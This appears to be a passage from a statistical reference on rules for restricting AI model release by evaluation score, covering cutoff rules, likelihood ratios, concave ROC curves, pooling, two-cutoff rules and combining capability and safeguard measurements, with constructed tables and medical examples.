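Restricting a model also gives up the good it would have done, which may grow with capability too. The previous section assumed that all misses are equally bad and that all false alarms are equally bad, which made the critical ratio a single number. If these harms vary with capability, the ratio is no longer a single number, and a cutoff may not be the best rule even if the monotonicity condition holds.

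When danger comes in degrees, the decision depends on the harm from releasing a model minus the benefit. By Lehmann's second theorem, cutoff rules are enough if this difference changes sign once, from negative to positive, as capability rises. Rising harm alone isn't enough. The table below uses made-up numbers, with harm and benefit in the same units and one model at each capability level.

| Capability | Harm of release | Benefit of release | Harm minus benefit | Cheaper action |
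|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | −2 | Release |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | −1 | Release |
| 3 | 12 | 7 | 5 | Restrict |
| 4 | 20 | 12 | 8 | Restrict |
| 5 | 26 | 30 | −4 | Release |

Harm rises with each level, but benefit jumps at the top level, perhaps because only the most capable model can find and repair software flaws faster than attackers exploit them. With an accurate test, the best rule restricts levels 3 and 4 and releases the rest, which saves 13 units compared with releasing everything. The best cutoff rule also restricts level 5, so it saves only 9 units.

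A regulator who thinks the top model is too dangerous to release has to dispute the figures in the last row. They could argue that the harm at level 5 is much more than 26, or that most of the benefit would arrive anyway through restricted access. Pointing out that level 5 is the most harmful model would not be enough, because the figures already account for that. Someone who wants to release the top model can't rely on its large benefit alone either, since level 4 has a larger benefit than level 3 and is still worth restricting.

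There can be no middle band if harm divided by benefit never falls as capability rises. The ratio can then pass 1 only once, so harm minus benefit changes sign at most once. In the table, the ratio rises from 0.33 to 1.71 at level 3, then falls to 1.67 at level 4 and 0.87 at level 5. The fall at level 4 doesn't change the sign of harm minus benefit because the ratio stays above 1.

The regulator sees a score rather than the capability, so it must average harm minus benefit over the capabilities that could have produced that score. Lehmann proves that if a quantity changes sign once, its average under a test with a monotone likelihood ratio changes sign at most once. Averaging can also remove sign changes. Suppose the test mixes up levels 4 and 5 in 40 percent of cases. Among models that score 5, the average of harm minus benefit is then 0.6 × (−4) + 0.4 × 8, or 0.8, so restricting them becomes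 the better action. A cutoff at level 3 is now the best rule available, but only because the regulator can no longer use the test to identify the models worth releasing.

### Several tiers of restriction

Regulators usually have more options than release and restriction. They might allow open release, access for vetted users only, or no release. In the last example, vetted access might let defenders use the most capable model while keeping it from attackers. With three tiers, the natural rule has two cutoffs, with vetted access starting at the lower one and no release at the higher one. Karlin and Rubin also covered this case, for any finite number of actions.

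Each capability level must have a best tier, and moving further from that tier, whether stricter or more lenient, must never reduce the loss. The best tier must also never become more lenient as capability rises. Each figure in this hypothetical table is the net loss from applying a tier at a given capability.

| Capability | Open release | Vetted access | No release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
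| 2 | 8 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 9 |
| 4 | 12 | 6 | 5 |

The best tier is open release at level 1, vetted access at levels 2 and 3, and no release at level 4. Two cutoffs are therefore enough, even though the comparison between open release and no release reverses three times. Withholding the model is worse than open release by 7 units at level 1, better by 5 at level 2, worse by 5 at level 3 and better by 7 at level 4. *Complementary Information Sources* (2026) uses the same sequence of differences to show that losses can have the required shape without single crossing between every two actions. The reversals don't affect which tier is best here because vetted access beats both alternatives at levels 2 and 3. The comparison between each pair of neighbouring tiers changes sign only once.

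Economists often impose single crossing on every pair of actions instead. Quah and Strulovici give a weaker condition that covers both approaches in *Comparative Statics, Informativeness, and the Interval Dominance Order*, and extend Karlin and Rubin's conclusion to it. Brown, Cohen and Strawderman prove a stronger result in *A Complete Class Theorem* for losses that grow on either side of the best action, provided the likelihood ratio is strictly monotone and some further conditions hold. Given any rule that sometimes treats a higher score more leniently, they construct a single ordered rule that is strictly better for every such loss. So people who disagree about the exact figures in a table like the one above can still agree to discard the disordered rule.

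A regulator could also release a model to only some of its potential users. Manski and Tetenov study a similar choice in medicine, where a planner uses the number of successes in a trial to decide what fraction of patients will receive a new treatment. If welfare is the overall success rate, the only rules worth considering treat nobody below a cutoff and everybody above it, with a split allowed exactly at the cutoff. A planner who is sufficiently averse to risk may do better by treating only some patients over a range of results, but can still consider only rules in which the share treated never falls as successes rise. For AI, this would support gradually narrowing access as scores increase, if the regulator cares much more about avoiding very bad outcomes than about the average.

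Some policies might define tiers by how likely the models in them are to be dangerous. *Ordinal Risk-Group Classification* (Toren, 2018) shows that a regulator can't freely choose the average risk of each tier, even if the score has a strictly monotone likelihood ratio. In Example A from the previous section, 5 percent of models are dangerous. If the regulator wants an average risk of 3 percent in the lowest tier, that tier's upper boundary must be at a score of 2.20. A model at that boundary already has a 37 percent chance of being dangerous, and the chance increases with the score, so the second tier can't have an average risk of 10 percent, wherever its upper boundary is. A regulator can avoid this problem by setting tiers by the risk at each boundary, because the risk rises continuously with the score in this example.

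Toren's tiers also rank models only by the probability of danger, not by how much harm a dangerous one would do. Taking severity into account can make a cutoff the best rule again. In the first constructed table of this reference, with a miss four times as bad as a false alarm, the best rule releases the six models that score eight, one of which is dangerous. But suppose that dangerous model would do three times as much harm as any other. Releasing the models that score eight would then mean a loss of 12 units, compared with 5 for restricting them. Restricting the models that score six is still worthwhile, so the best rule is now a cutoff at five, even though the probability of danger dips as before.

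When severity varies, a higher score can also mean lower expected harm. Suppose the probability of danger rises from 10 to 20 to 30 percent over three scores, but the harm done by a dangerous model at those scores is 1, 10 and 4 units. Expected harm is then 0.1, 2.0 and 1.2 units. If restrictions cost the same at all three scores, models with the middle score have the strongest case for the strictest tier, even though the monotonicity condition holds. Expected harm is certain to rise with the score only if neither the probability that a model is dangerous nor the average harm done by a dangerous model falls as the score rises.

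## What does the ROC curve reveal about the condition?

The constructed examples so far list how many dangerous and safe models get each score. Statisticians often draw the same information as a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots a test's hit rate against its false-alarm rate at every cutoff. Gneiting and Vogel (2018), in *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves*, count nearly 8,000 papers that used one in 2017. The monotonicity condition corresponds to a simple feature of the curve's shape, so anyone with the curve can look for a violation without knowing the underlying scores.

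### The slope at each cutoff

The curve starts in the bottom left corner, where the cutoff is so high that the rule restricts no models and both rates are zero. As the cutoff falls, the curve moves up each time the rule restricts another dangerous model and right each time it restricts another safe one. It ends in the top right corner, where the rule restricts every model. The first constructed table in this reference, with 5 dangerous models and 95 safe ones, gives these points.

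| Scores restricted | False-alarm rate | Hit rate | Slope from previous point |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | – |
| 8 | 5.3% | 20% | 3.8 |
| 6 and above | 9.5% | 60% | 9.5 |
| 4 and above | 20% | 80% | 1.9 |
| 2 and above | 40% | 100% | 1.0 |
| All | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The curve's slopes are the likelihood ratios from the original table. Lowering the cutoff from seven to five adds only the models that score six. The curve therefore rises by the share of dangerous models that score six and moves right by the share of safe models that do. The slope is the first share divided by the second, which is the likelihood ratio. For continuous scores, *Optimal ROC Curves from Score Variable Threshold Tests* (2020) gets the same result by differentiating the two rates. The slope at a cutoff is the density of dangerous models there divided by the density of safe ones.

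The curve starts with the highest scores, so if the likelihood ratio never falls as the score rises, the slope never increases from left to right. Such a curve is *concave*, meaning that no straight line between two of its points passes above it. The curve in the table is not concave, because its slope increases from 3.8 to 9.5. At a false-alarm rate of 5.3 percent, its hit rate is 20 percent, but a straight line from the bottom left corner to the point for a cutoff at five is at 33 percent. A part of the curve below such a line is called a *dent*.

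Other fields use different names for a concave ROC curve. Gneiting and Vogel warn that machine-learning texts usually call it "convex", and that psychological and medical texts call it "proper". Tcheuko and Samuelson (2013), in *Properties of the Nonparametric Maximum Likelihood ROC Model*, write "convex" although they work on medical images. *Determining Roe and Metz model parameters*, which deals with simulated ratings by radiologists, uses "proper" and calls dents "hooks".

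A curve with a dent can still lie entirely above the diagonal between the two corners. The hit rate equals the false-alarm rate on the diagonal, so if the curve never goes below it, dangerous models' scores are stochastically larger than safe models' scores. Mösching and Dümbgen (2020) prove in *Estimation of a Likelihood Ratio Ordered Family of Distributions* that the monotonicity condition holds exactly when this ordering also holds within every range of scores. The earlier counterexample with 40 models fails that test. Its curve stays above the diagonal, but among models with a middle or high score, 3 of the 9 dangerous ones score high, compared with 6 of the 9 safe ones.

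### Three equivalent statements

Gneiting and Vogel prove that the following statements are equivalent:

- The ROC curve is concave.
- The likelihood ratio never falls as the score rises.
- The probability of the event, here that the model is dangerous, never falls as the score rises.

The last two statements are the two forms of the monotonicity condition, which are equivalent by Bayes' rule. Gneiting and Vogel connect them to the curve separately for continuous and discrete scores. In the continuous case, they assume that both groups' scores have continuous, positive densities over the same interval. The curve is then differentiable, so it is concave exactly when its slope never increases from left to right. The slope at each point is the likelihood ratio at the corresponding cutoff, and the cutoff falls from left to right, so the first two statements are equivalent.

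In the discrete case, the curve consists of straight segments, one for each score. It is concave exactly when no segment is steeper than the one to its left, which means that no score has a larger likelihood ratio than the next higher score. Scores that no safe model gets need separate treatment because their likelihood ratio is infinite and their segments are vertical. Gneiting and Vogel show that if any of the three statements is true, such scores can occur only at the top of the scale. Their segments then run up the left edge of the plot, so the curve stays concave.

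Textbooks had long mentioned that concavity matters, but Gneiting and Vogel knew of no earlier rigorous treatment. Mösching and Dümbgen extend the equivalence between the first two statements to any pair of distributions, including mixtures of discrete and continuous ones. In one of their examples, adapted here to AI models, half the safe models score exactly 0, the other half score exactly 1, and the dangerous models are spread evenly in between. The curve runs along the bottom to a false-alarm rate of 50 percent, then straight up to the top, then right to the corner. It has a large dent on the left because every model with the top score is safe.

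A concave curve also means that no other rule based on the score does better than a single cutoff at the same false-alarm rate. Statisticians already knew that the best possible ROC curve must be concave. *Optimal ROC Curves from Score Variable Threshold Tests* proves the converse for curves made by moving one cutoff along a continuous score. If the slope keeps falling from left to right, the likelihood ratio keeps rising with the score, so every cutoff is the best rule at its false-alarm rate by the Neyman–Pearson lemma.

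A concave ROC curve in a published evaluation supports a cutoff on the raw score only if the evaluators made the curve by moving a cutoff along that score. *Proper likelihood ratio based ROC curves for general binary classification problems* (Sacchetto and Gasparini, 2018) shows that restricting models by their likelihood ratio always produces a concave curve, even if the ratio rises and falls with the score.

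### Reading the best cutoff off the curve

The best cutoff depends on the critical ratio *k*, the likelihood ratio above which restricting costs less than releasing. Write *h* for a rule's hit rate and *f* for its false-alarm rate. With the prior *p* and the costs C_miss and C_alarm as before, misses cost *p* × (1 − *h*) × C_miss per model on average, and false alarms cost (1 − *p*) × *f* × C_alarm. By the definition of *k*, the total is

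*p* × C_miss × (1 − *h* + *k* × *f*).

The best cutoff is therefore the one with the largest value of *h* − *kf*. All points with the same value lie on a straight line of slope *k*, and higher lines are better. Someone can find the best cutoff by holding a ruler at slope *k* above the curve and sliding it down, without turning it, until it touches the curve. On a smooth concave curve, it touches where the slope equals *k*. On a curve made of straight segments, it usually touches at a corner where the slope changes from above *k* to below it.

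For the table above, if *k* is 4.75, the ruler first touches the point for a cutoff at five, where *h* − *kf* is 0.15. That is higher than the 0 from releasing every model and the −0.05 from restricting only those that score eight. If *k* is exactly 1.9, the ruler lies along the whole segment for models that score four, so the cutoffs at the segment's two ends are equally good.

A cutoff inside a dent is never the best one, whatever the value of *k*. Suppose the point for one cutoff lies below the straight line between the points for two others. The point directly above it on the line has the same false-alarm rate and a higher hit rate, so its *h* − *kf* is larger. Along the line, *h* − *kf* rises steadily, falls steadily or stays constant, so at least one end has a value at least as large as that higher point's. The cutoff at that end is therefore better than the one in the dent.

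So a regulator can rule out a cutoff at seven for the table above without knowing the prior or the costs. If *k* is above 6.3, the slope of the line across the dent, restricting no model is better than a cutoff at seven. If *k* is below 6.3, a cutoff at five is better than one at seven. If *k* is exactly 6.3, both options are better than a cutoff at seven.

### A dent among twelve models

Gneiting and Vogel illustrate this with a made-up data set of twelve cases and seven score values. Suppose the cases are AI models, six dangerous and six safe. Each row gives the rates for a rule that restricts every model with that score or higher.

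| Score | Dangerous | Safe | False-alarm rate | Hit rate | Share dangerous | Share after pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/6 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2/6 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 1/6 | 4/6 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 3/6 | 5/6 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 5/6 | 5/6 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 5/6 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The curve goes straight up the left edge to a hit rate of 2/6, because both models that score six or seven are dangerous. It then climbs with a slope of 2 to a hit rate of 4/6, and with a slope of 1/2 to 5/6. Because both models that score three are safe, it then stays flat until it meets the diagonal at a false-alarm rate of 5/6. Finally, it goes straight up to the top edge and along it to the corner.

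The dent is where the curve meets the diagonal, at the point for the rule that restricts every model scoring three or more. That rule catches 5 of the 6 dangerous models but also restricts 5 of the 6 safe ones. Restricting only models that score above three still catches 5 dangerous models and restricts only 3 safe ones.

The *pool-adjacent-violators* algorithm removes dents by merging scores. It finds a score with a larger share of dangerous models than the next higher score, merges the two, recalculates their combined share and repeats until the share never falls as the score rises. Here, the only model that scores two is dangerous and both models that score three are safe, so the algorithm merges them into a group with a share of 1/3. Models that score four already have the same share, so the algorithm stops. The seven scores end up with four different probabilities, 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1.

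If we redraw the ROC curve with these probabilities as the scores, a straight line of slope 1/2 replaces the dent. The new curve is the *concave hull* of the original, the lowest concave curve that is nowhere below it. Tcheuko and Samuelson prove that pooling gives the maximum-likelihood fit to the data among all fits in which the likelihood ratio never falls.

But pooling can't show that the condition holds, because it produces probabilities that never fall as the score rises for any data, even with random labels. Pooling also makes the score look slightly better. In the twelve-model example, it raises the area under the curve, a common summary of how well a score separates two groups, from 0.78 to 0.81 without adding any information about the models.

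### Tossing a coin, or treating scores alike

A regulator can reach any point on the hull by choosing at random between two cutoffs. In the twelve-model example, suppose the regulator restricts every model that scores four or more and tosses a coin for each model that scores two or three. On average, this restricts 4 of the 6 safe models and 5.5 of the 6 dangerous ones. That result is halfway along the line between the points for a cutoff below four and a cutoff below two.

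Sacchetto and Gasparini's example shows how much each approach gains. Scores run from 0 to 3, and the safe group is spread evenly over that range. Of the dangerous group, 1/18 score below 1, 10/18 score between 1 and 2, and 7/18 score above 2. The likelihood ratio rises from 0.17 to 1.67 and then drops to 1.17. Each of these rules restricts one third of the safe group:

| Rule | Hit rate |
|---|---|
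| Restrict scores above 2 | 39% |
| Toss a coin for each score above 1 | 47% |
| Restrict scores between 1 and 2 | 56% |

The cutoff does worse than the coin, so Pesce and colleagues object to using a score with a dented curve directly. Gneiting and Vogel quote their view that doing so "must be considered irrational" and, for medical decisions, unethical. Someone who uses such a cutoff accepts some misses they could avoid without learning anything more about the cases.

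A coin toss might be hard to defend to a developer whose model was restricted while another with the same score was released. The regulator can avoid randomising by using only the cutoffs at the corners of the hull, which means treating all the scores in a merged group alike. This removes every cutoff inside a dent, but it still performs worse than the best rule in the example, which restricts models with middle scores and releases those with top scores.

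*Optimal ROC Curves from Score Variable Threshold Tests* gives a way to draw the curve for the best rules from the dented curve alone. For each likelihood ratio, the method lays all the parts of the curve that are at least that steep end to end, starting from the bottom left corner. The end of the last part is a point on the best curve. In the first table, this method puts the segment for the sixes before the one for the eights. At a false-alarm rate of 4.2 percent, the best curve has a hit rate of 40 percent, compared with 27 percent for the hull. The best curve shows how much a better rule would gain, but writing down that rule requires knowing which scores belong to which part of the dented curve.

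### What the curve leaves open

The ROC curve does not show the prior or the costs, so it does not give the share of dangerous models at a score or the slope *k* for the ruler. Gneiting and Vogel prove that the curve determines how scores and outcomes occur together only when combined with the share of events and the overall distribution of scores.

The area under the curve is even less informative about the condition. It is the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous model outscores a randomly chosen safe one, counting ties as half. The first table violates the condition, yet its area is 0.88, which is "strong" on Gneiting and Vogel's proposed scale.

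Coarse reporting can hide a dent in the curve. If evaluators reported a score of six or eight only as "more than five", the first two segments of that curve would merge into one with a slope of 6.3, and the whole curve would be concave. If they reported only whether each model passed one cutoff, the curve would have a single point between the corners and would be concave whenever the hit rate was at least as high as the false-alarm rate. It would therefore give no information about the order of scores on either side of the cutoff.

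A dent can also arise by chance. In the twelve-model example, it depends on one dangerous model with a score of two. Suppose that each model scoring two or three has a one in three chance of being dangerous, so there is no real dent between these scores. With one model at two and two at three, the lower score would still show a larger share of dangerous models 30 percent of the time.

Hajek and Kang (2022), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Optimal Receiver Operating Characteristic Curves*, point out that curves estimated from samples are typically not concave, even when the scores are true likelihood ratios and the real curve must be concave. They also bound how far such an estimate is likely to be from the real curve, measuring distance by how far one curve must shift, both sideways and vertically, to enclose the other. By their bound, 220 dangerous and 220 safe models are enough for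 a 95 percent chance that the estimate is within 0.1. With only 5 dangerous models, the bound at the same confidence is never tighter than about 0.6, however many safe models there are, which guarantees almost nothing because both rates run only from 0 to 1.

A dent in a smooth curve may come from the formula that the analyst fitted. The most common formula assumes that both groups have normally distributed scores, and its curve is concave only if the two groups' spreads are equal. Gneiting and Vogel fitted it to 5,449 rain forecasts for West Africa and got a curve that was not concave. Their own, more flexible formula fitted the same data slightly better and gave a concave curve, though they had not required one.

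Tcheuko and Samuelson rely on knowledge from outside the data to decide whether a dent is real. In the study they use, radiologists rated lesions on X-ray images from one to ten by how confident they were that each was malignant. One radiologist's ratings produce a curve with several dents, which Tcheuko and Samuelson treat as noise. They argue that doctors don't systematically give lower ratings to images that show disease, and note that the average curve across all the radiologists supports this. A regulator who dismisses a dent in a curve for AI models would need a comparable reason to believe that more dangerous models don't systematically get lower scores.

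## What goes wrong when risk does not rise with the score?

If a dent in the ROC curve is real, the scores whose likelihood ratio exceeds the critical ratio *k* may not all lie above one cutoff. The table below uses made-up numbers to show three ways this can happen. Each example has 100 dangerous and 100 safe models, with the safe ones spread evenly over five scores. Because the two groups are the same size and both kinds of error count equally, *k* is 1.

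| Shape | Likelihood ratio at scores 1 to 5 | Best rule restricts | Errors | Best cutoff rule restricts | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High at both ends | 1.5, 0.5, 0.25, 0.75, 2 | 1 and 5 | 70 | 5 | 80 |
| High in the middle | 0.25, 0.5, 2.5, 1.25, 0.5 | 3 and 4 | 65 | 3 to 5 | 75 |
| Local dip | 0.25, 0.5, 1.5, 0.75, 2 | 3 and 5 | 70 | 3 to 5 | 75 |

If risk is high at both ends of the score range, the best rule has two cutoffs and releases the models that score between them. If risk is high in the middle, the best rule restricts the models in that band and releases those on either side. If risk dips locally as the score rises, the rule needs separate restricted intervals, and with several dips it may need several of them.

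A single cutoff is still the best rule for some values of *k*, which depend on the shape of the risk curve. With high risk at both ends, a single cutoff at the top is best when *k* is above 1.5, because the low end is then not worth restricting. With high risk in the middle, a single cutoff is best when *k* is below 0.5, because misses are then bad enough that even the top score deserves restriction. With a local dip in risk, a single cutoff is best unless *k* is between 0.75 and 1.5.

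### Medical tests with danger at both ends

Doctors often deal with the first shape. In *ROC curve generalization for non-monotone relationships*, Martínez-Camblor, Corral and colleagues give the example of dialysis patients, who are more likely to die if their blood calcium or phosphate is high or low. The researchers also studied white blood cell counts in 188 children in two Spanish intensive care units. A moderate rise in the count is the normal response to injury, but a very large rise or a very weak response makes recovery less likely.

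Twelve of the children were at high risk of dying, according to two standard clinical scores. Their mean count was higher than that of the other children (18,326 against 14,291), but their median was lower (11,400 against 13,400), so it isn't clear whether a doctor using a single cutoff should worry about high counts or low ones. The area under the ROC curve was 0.52 for a single cutoff, where 0.5 is no better than chance, and 0.74 for two cutoffs. Flagging counts below 10,200 or above 24,900 caught 9 of the 12 high-risk children and falsely flagged 36 percent of the others. These rates are probably optimistic, because the cutoffs were chosen on the same data and there were only 12 high-risk children.

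*movieROC* (Pérez-Fernández, Martínez-Camblor and Corral-Blanco, 2025) reports a similar pattern in tissue from 62 people with liver cancer. For one gene, measurements in tumours tended to be more extreme, both high and low, than those in the healthy tissue beside them. At a false-alarm rate of about 10 percent, a single cutoff detected 31 percent of the tumours and a pair of cutoffs detected 40 percent.

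A second cutoff doesn't always help this much. Alavi Majd, Baghestani and colleagues (2014), in *Generalization of the Receiver-Operating Characteristic Curve to Determine the Normal Hemoglobin Range*, followed 600 pregnant women in Tehran, 172 of whom had complications such as preterm delivery. Earlier studies had linked both low and high haemoglobin to such outcomes. Alavi Majd and colleagues argue that an analyst should choose the two cutoffs together. An analyst who chooses only the upper cutoff will count women with low haemoglobin who had complications as cases that the test missed, which distorts the choice of cutoff.

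The study's best haemoglobin range, 10 to 12.4, had a hit rate of 76.2 percent and cleared 48 percent of healthy women, but almost all of that performance came from the upper cutoff. A range starting at 9.1 performed nearly as well, with a hit rate of 75.6 percent, and cleared 47.7 percent of healthy women. It would flag almost nobody for a low value, because the lowest haemoglobin in the sample was 9.

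### Example B: more spread among the dangerous models

The same thing can happen when both groups' distributions are known exactly. In Example B, which is constructed, safe models' scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, as in Example A. Dangerous models' scores have mean 1 and standard deviation 2. Dividing the second density by the first gives

L(*s*) = ½ exp((3*s*² + 2*s* − 1)/8).

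Unlike in Example A, the squared terms don't cancel, so the ratio has a minimum of 0.42 at a score of −1/3 and rises without limit on both sides. A very low score is evidence of danger because safe models almost never produce one.

Suppose 5 percent of models are dangerous and a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, so *k* is 1.9. L(*s*) equals 1.9 at two scores, −2.33 and 1.67. The best rule restricts models that score below the first or above the second.

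| Rule | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release every model | 0% | 0% | 0.500 |
| Restrict above 1.67 | 37% | 4.8% | 0.361 |
| Restrict above 1.67 or below −2.33 | 42% | 5.8% | 0.346 |

Losses are per model, with a false alarm counted as 1 unit and a miss as 10. The lower region adds 5 percentage points to the hit rate and reduces the average loss by about 4 percent. Compared with releasing every model, the single cutoff achieves 90 percent of the best rule's reduction in loss, even though the score clearly violates the monotonicity condition. A regulator might reasonably decide that the other 10 percent isn't worth a more complicated rule.

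The shape also stops mattering when misses are bad enough. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, *k* falls to 0.19. The likelihood ratio is above that at every score, so the best rule restricts every model. Even among models with the safest possible score, −1/3, 2.2 percent are dangerous, and the regulator will tolerate only about 1 percent. A cutoff can also restrict every model, so it does as well as the best rule. The test is too weak to justify clearing any model, whatever rule is applied to its score.

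The shape has the largest effect on which models are released somewhere between these cases. If a miss is 38 times as bad as a false alarm, *k* is 0.5, and the best rule releases models that score between −1 and 1/3. A single cutoff can release those models only if it also releases everything below −1, where the ratio is above *k*. That does worse than restricting every model, which is the best a single cutoff can do when a miss is between about 33 and 45 times as bad as a false alarm. With *k* at 0.5, using two cutoffs instead of one lowers the average loss by only about 5 percent, from 0.95 to 0.90, but it releases 47 percent of safe models instead of none.

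### Why the area under the curve misses the problem

Evaluators often summarize a score by the area under its ROC curve, but the area does not show whether the score meets the condition. In Example B, which violates the condition, the area is 0.67. If the dangerous models' scores instead had a mean of 0.63 and the same standard deviation as the safe models', 1, the area would still be 0.67, but the likelihood ratio would rise with the score everywhere and the curve would be concave.

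Which of the two scores is more useful depends on the false-alarm rate. At a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, a cutoff catches 37 percent of dangerous models in Example B but only 16 percent with the comparison score. At a false-alarm rate of 90 percent, it catches 87 percent in Example B and 97 percent with the comparison score. Example B's cutoff then does worse than restricting 90 percent of models at random, which would catch about 90 percent of the dangerous ones. The area averages the hit rate over all false-alarm rates, including many that no regulator would choose.

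When a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, as in the previous table, the best cutoff on the comparison score gives an average loss of 0.466, while a cutoff on Example B's score gives 0.361. Example B's score is therefore better for this regulator, even with a single cutoff, although it violates the condition.

An area under the ROC curve of 0.5 doesn't prove that a score is useless. Martínez-Camblor and colleagues describe an example by Hilden in which every healthy person has a value between 80 and 120, half the diseased people are below 80 and half are above 120. A randomly chosen diseased person has a higher value than a randomly chosen healthy one exactly half the time, so the area is 0.5. Yet two cutoffs, at 80 and 120, classify everyone correctly. In *Statistical Evaluation of Medical Tests*, Inácio, Rodríguez-Álvarez and Gayoso-Diz (2020) warn that the single-cutoff rule behind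 the usual ROC curve may not be the best one for a test. If the whole curve lies below the diagonal, they suggest reversing the rule so that low values indicate disease, but in Hilden's example this would leave the area at 0.5.

### Adding a second cutoff

When risk is high at both ends of the score, the most direct fix is to add a lower cutoff and restrict models below it too. Many pairs of cutoffs produce the same false-alarm rate, and the best of these pairs has the same likelihood ratio at both cutoffs. If the ratio were higher at the lower cutoff, the regulator could restrict a few more models there and a few fewer at the upper one, catching more dangerous models without restricting more safe ones.

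With the best pair of cutoffs in Example B, 4.8 percent of safe models are false alarms because they score above the upper cutoff, and 1 percent because they score below the lower one. Splitting the same total of false alarms evenly would put the cutoffs at −1.90 and 1.90 and reduce the hit rate from 42 to 40 percent. A single cutoff with the same false-alarm rate would have a hit rate of 39 percent, so a badly chosen second cutoff can lose much of the gain over using just one.

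When both groups' scores are normally distributed and the dangerous group's are more spread out, the best rule restricts models that score below one cutoff or above a second, higher one, because the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is a parabola with its lowest point in the middle. If the safe group's scores are more spread out, the parabola is upside down and the best rule restricts models that score between two cutoffs. *The gROC curve and the optimal classification* (Martínez-Camblor and Pérez-Fernández, 2025) shows more generally that restricting both ends does as well as any rule using the score if the likelihood ratio has no local peak.

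### Replacing the score by its likelihood ratio

A regulator can also keep a single cutoff and change the score. The likelihood ratio in Example B depends only on how far a score is from −1/3, so the regulator can use that distance as the new score. With *k* at 1.9, a single cutoff at a distance of 2.00 restricts the same models as the two original cutoffs. The area under the curve rises from 0.67 to 0.74, although the test and the models are unchanged.

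This works for any shape, but someone has to estimate the ratio. Simple guesses can fall short, as they did for the white blood cell counts. Martínez-Camblor and colleagues tried measuring how far each child's count was from the mean, median or midpoint of the low-risk group. The best of these gave an area of 0.69, compared with 0.74 for two freely chosen cutoffs. They note that a suitable transformation is harder to find when the distributions are skewed.

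A more systematic method is to use regression to estimate the probability of danger at each score, then use that probability as the new score. This works because the probability puts the scores in the same order as the likelihood ratio. The regression must allow the probability to rise over some scores and fall over others. In Example B, the log-odds of danger are exactly quadratic in the score, so a logistic regression that includes the square of the score can recover the right order. A logistic regression that includes only the score cannot, because its fitted probability always rises or always falls, regardless of the data.

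*Logistic regression analysis with standardized markers* (2013) takes a related approach, modelling the log of the ROC curve's slope, which is the log of the likelihood ratio. It points out that this makes it easy to force the curve to be concave. Doing so helps if the analyst has independent grounds for believing that risk rises with the score. Otherwise, it rules out by assumption the failure the analyst should be looking for.

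*Improving the biomarker diagnostic capacity via functional transformations* (Martínez-Camblor, Pérez-Fernández and Díaz-Coto, 2018) compared several repairs on a score whose likelihood ratio is high in the middle of its range. The task was to tell women's voices from men's by the most common frequency in each of 3,168 recordings, half of them by women. The women had a higher average frequency, but the clearer difference was that their frequencies were more often in the middle of the range.

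| Rule or new score | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| One cutoff on the frequency | 0.581 |
| A band of frequencies | 0.741 |
| Logistic regression with a cubic curve | 0.725 |
| Logistic regression with a flexible curve (spline) | 0.786 |
| A separate value for each observed frequency | 0.997 |

Almost every frequency occurred in recordings from only one sex, so the function in the last row could assign each frequency the correct answer and get a nearly perfect result on the existing data, but it would be of little use for new recordings. The band does slightly better than the cubic curve and not much worse than the flexible one, and it is much easier to describe.

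### Adding a second measurement

Rescoring can't separate models that have the same score, but a second measurement might. Suppose a regulator scores each model's capability and the weakness of its safeguards, both from 0 to 100. Each model scores either 20 or 80 on capability, and either 10 (strong safeguards) or 90 (weak safeguards) on weakness. The next table gives made-up counts for 10 dangerous and 90 safe models.

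| | Strong safeguards | Weak safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Low capability | 0 dangerous, 35 safe; average score 15 | 1 dangerous, 33 safe; average score 55 |
| High capability | 3 dangerous, 12 safe; average score 45 | 6 dangerous, 10 safe; average score 85 |

In this example, highly capable models with strong safeguards are sometimes dangerous, perhaps because attackers can bypass the safeguards. Weak models with poor safeguards are rarely dangerous because they can do little, yet they have the higher average. As the average rises from 15 to 85, the likelihood ratio rises from 0 to 2.25, falls to 0.27, then rises to 5.4. The average therefore violates the monotonicity condition, even though each measurement satisfies it by itself.

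If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, *k* is 0.9. The best rule restricts both groups of highly capable models, with 1 miss and 22 false alarms, for a loss of 32. The best cutoff on the average score restricts only the models that score 85, with 4 misses and 10 false alarms, for a loss of 50. The joint likelihood ratio, calculated for each combination of the two measurements, gives the best rule directly.

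In this case, changing the weights would also work. If capability counts for more than 4/7 of the total, highly capable models with strong safeguards rank above less capable ones with weak safeguards, and the likelihood ratio rises throughout. But for some patterns of risk, no choice of weights works. Suppose a model is dangerous only if it is fairly capable and its safeguards are fairly weak. A model that scores 60 on both measurements is dangerous, while a model that scores 100 on one and 30 on the other is safe, whichever is higher. Any weighted average gives the dangerous model 60. The averages of the two safe models always add up to 130, so at least one of them scores 65 or more and ranks above the dangerous model.

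Some designers instead use a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and so gives a low score more influence. In the last example, it gives the lopsided models 55 and correctly puts them below the dangerous model. But in the two-by-two table, it still ranks weak models with poor safeguards (42) above capable models with good safeguards (28). No formula for combining scores is right for every case, because the right one depends on which combinations of scores are dangerous.

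*Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (Bousetouane, 2026) describes an index that takes the geometric mean of four scores for an AI agent's readiness, covering its behaviour, the context it works in, compliance and governance. Bousetouane, who is affiliated with the company behind the index, argues that a geometric mean only limits how far a strong score can make up for a weak one. The index therefore adds hard blocks. For instance, a critical safety failure caps an agent's total below the level needed for release, however good its other scores are. Such a block is a separate rule about one measurement, and a regulator can justify it only with evidence about that measurement.

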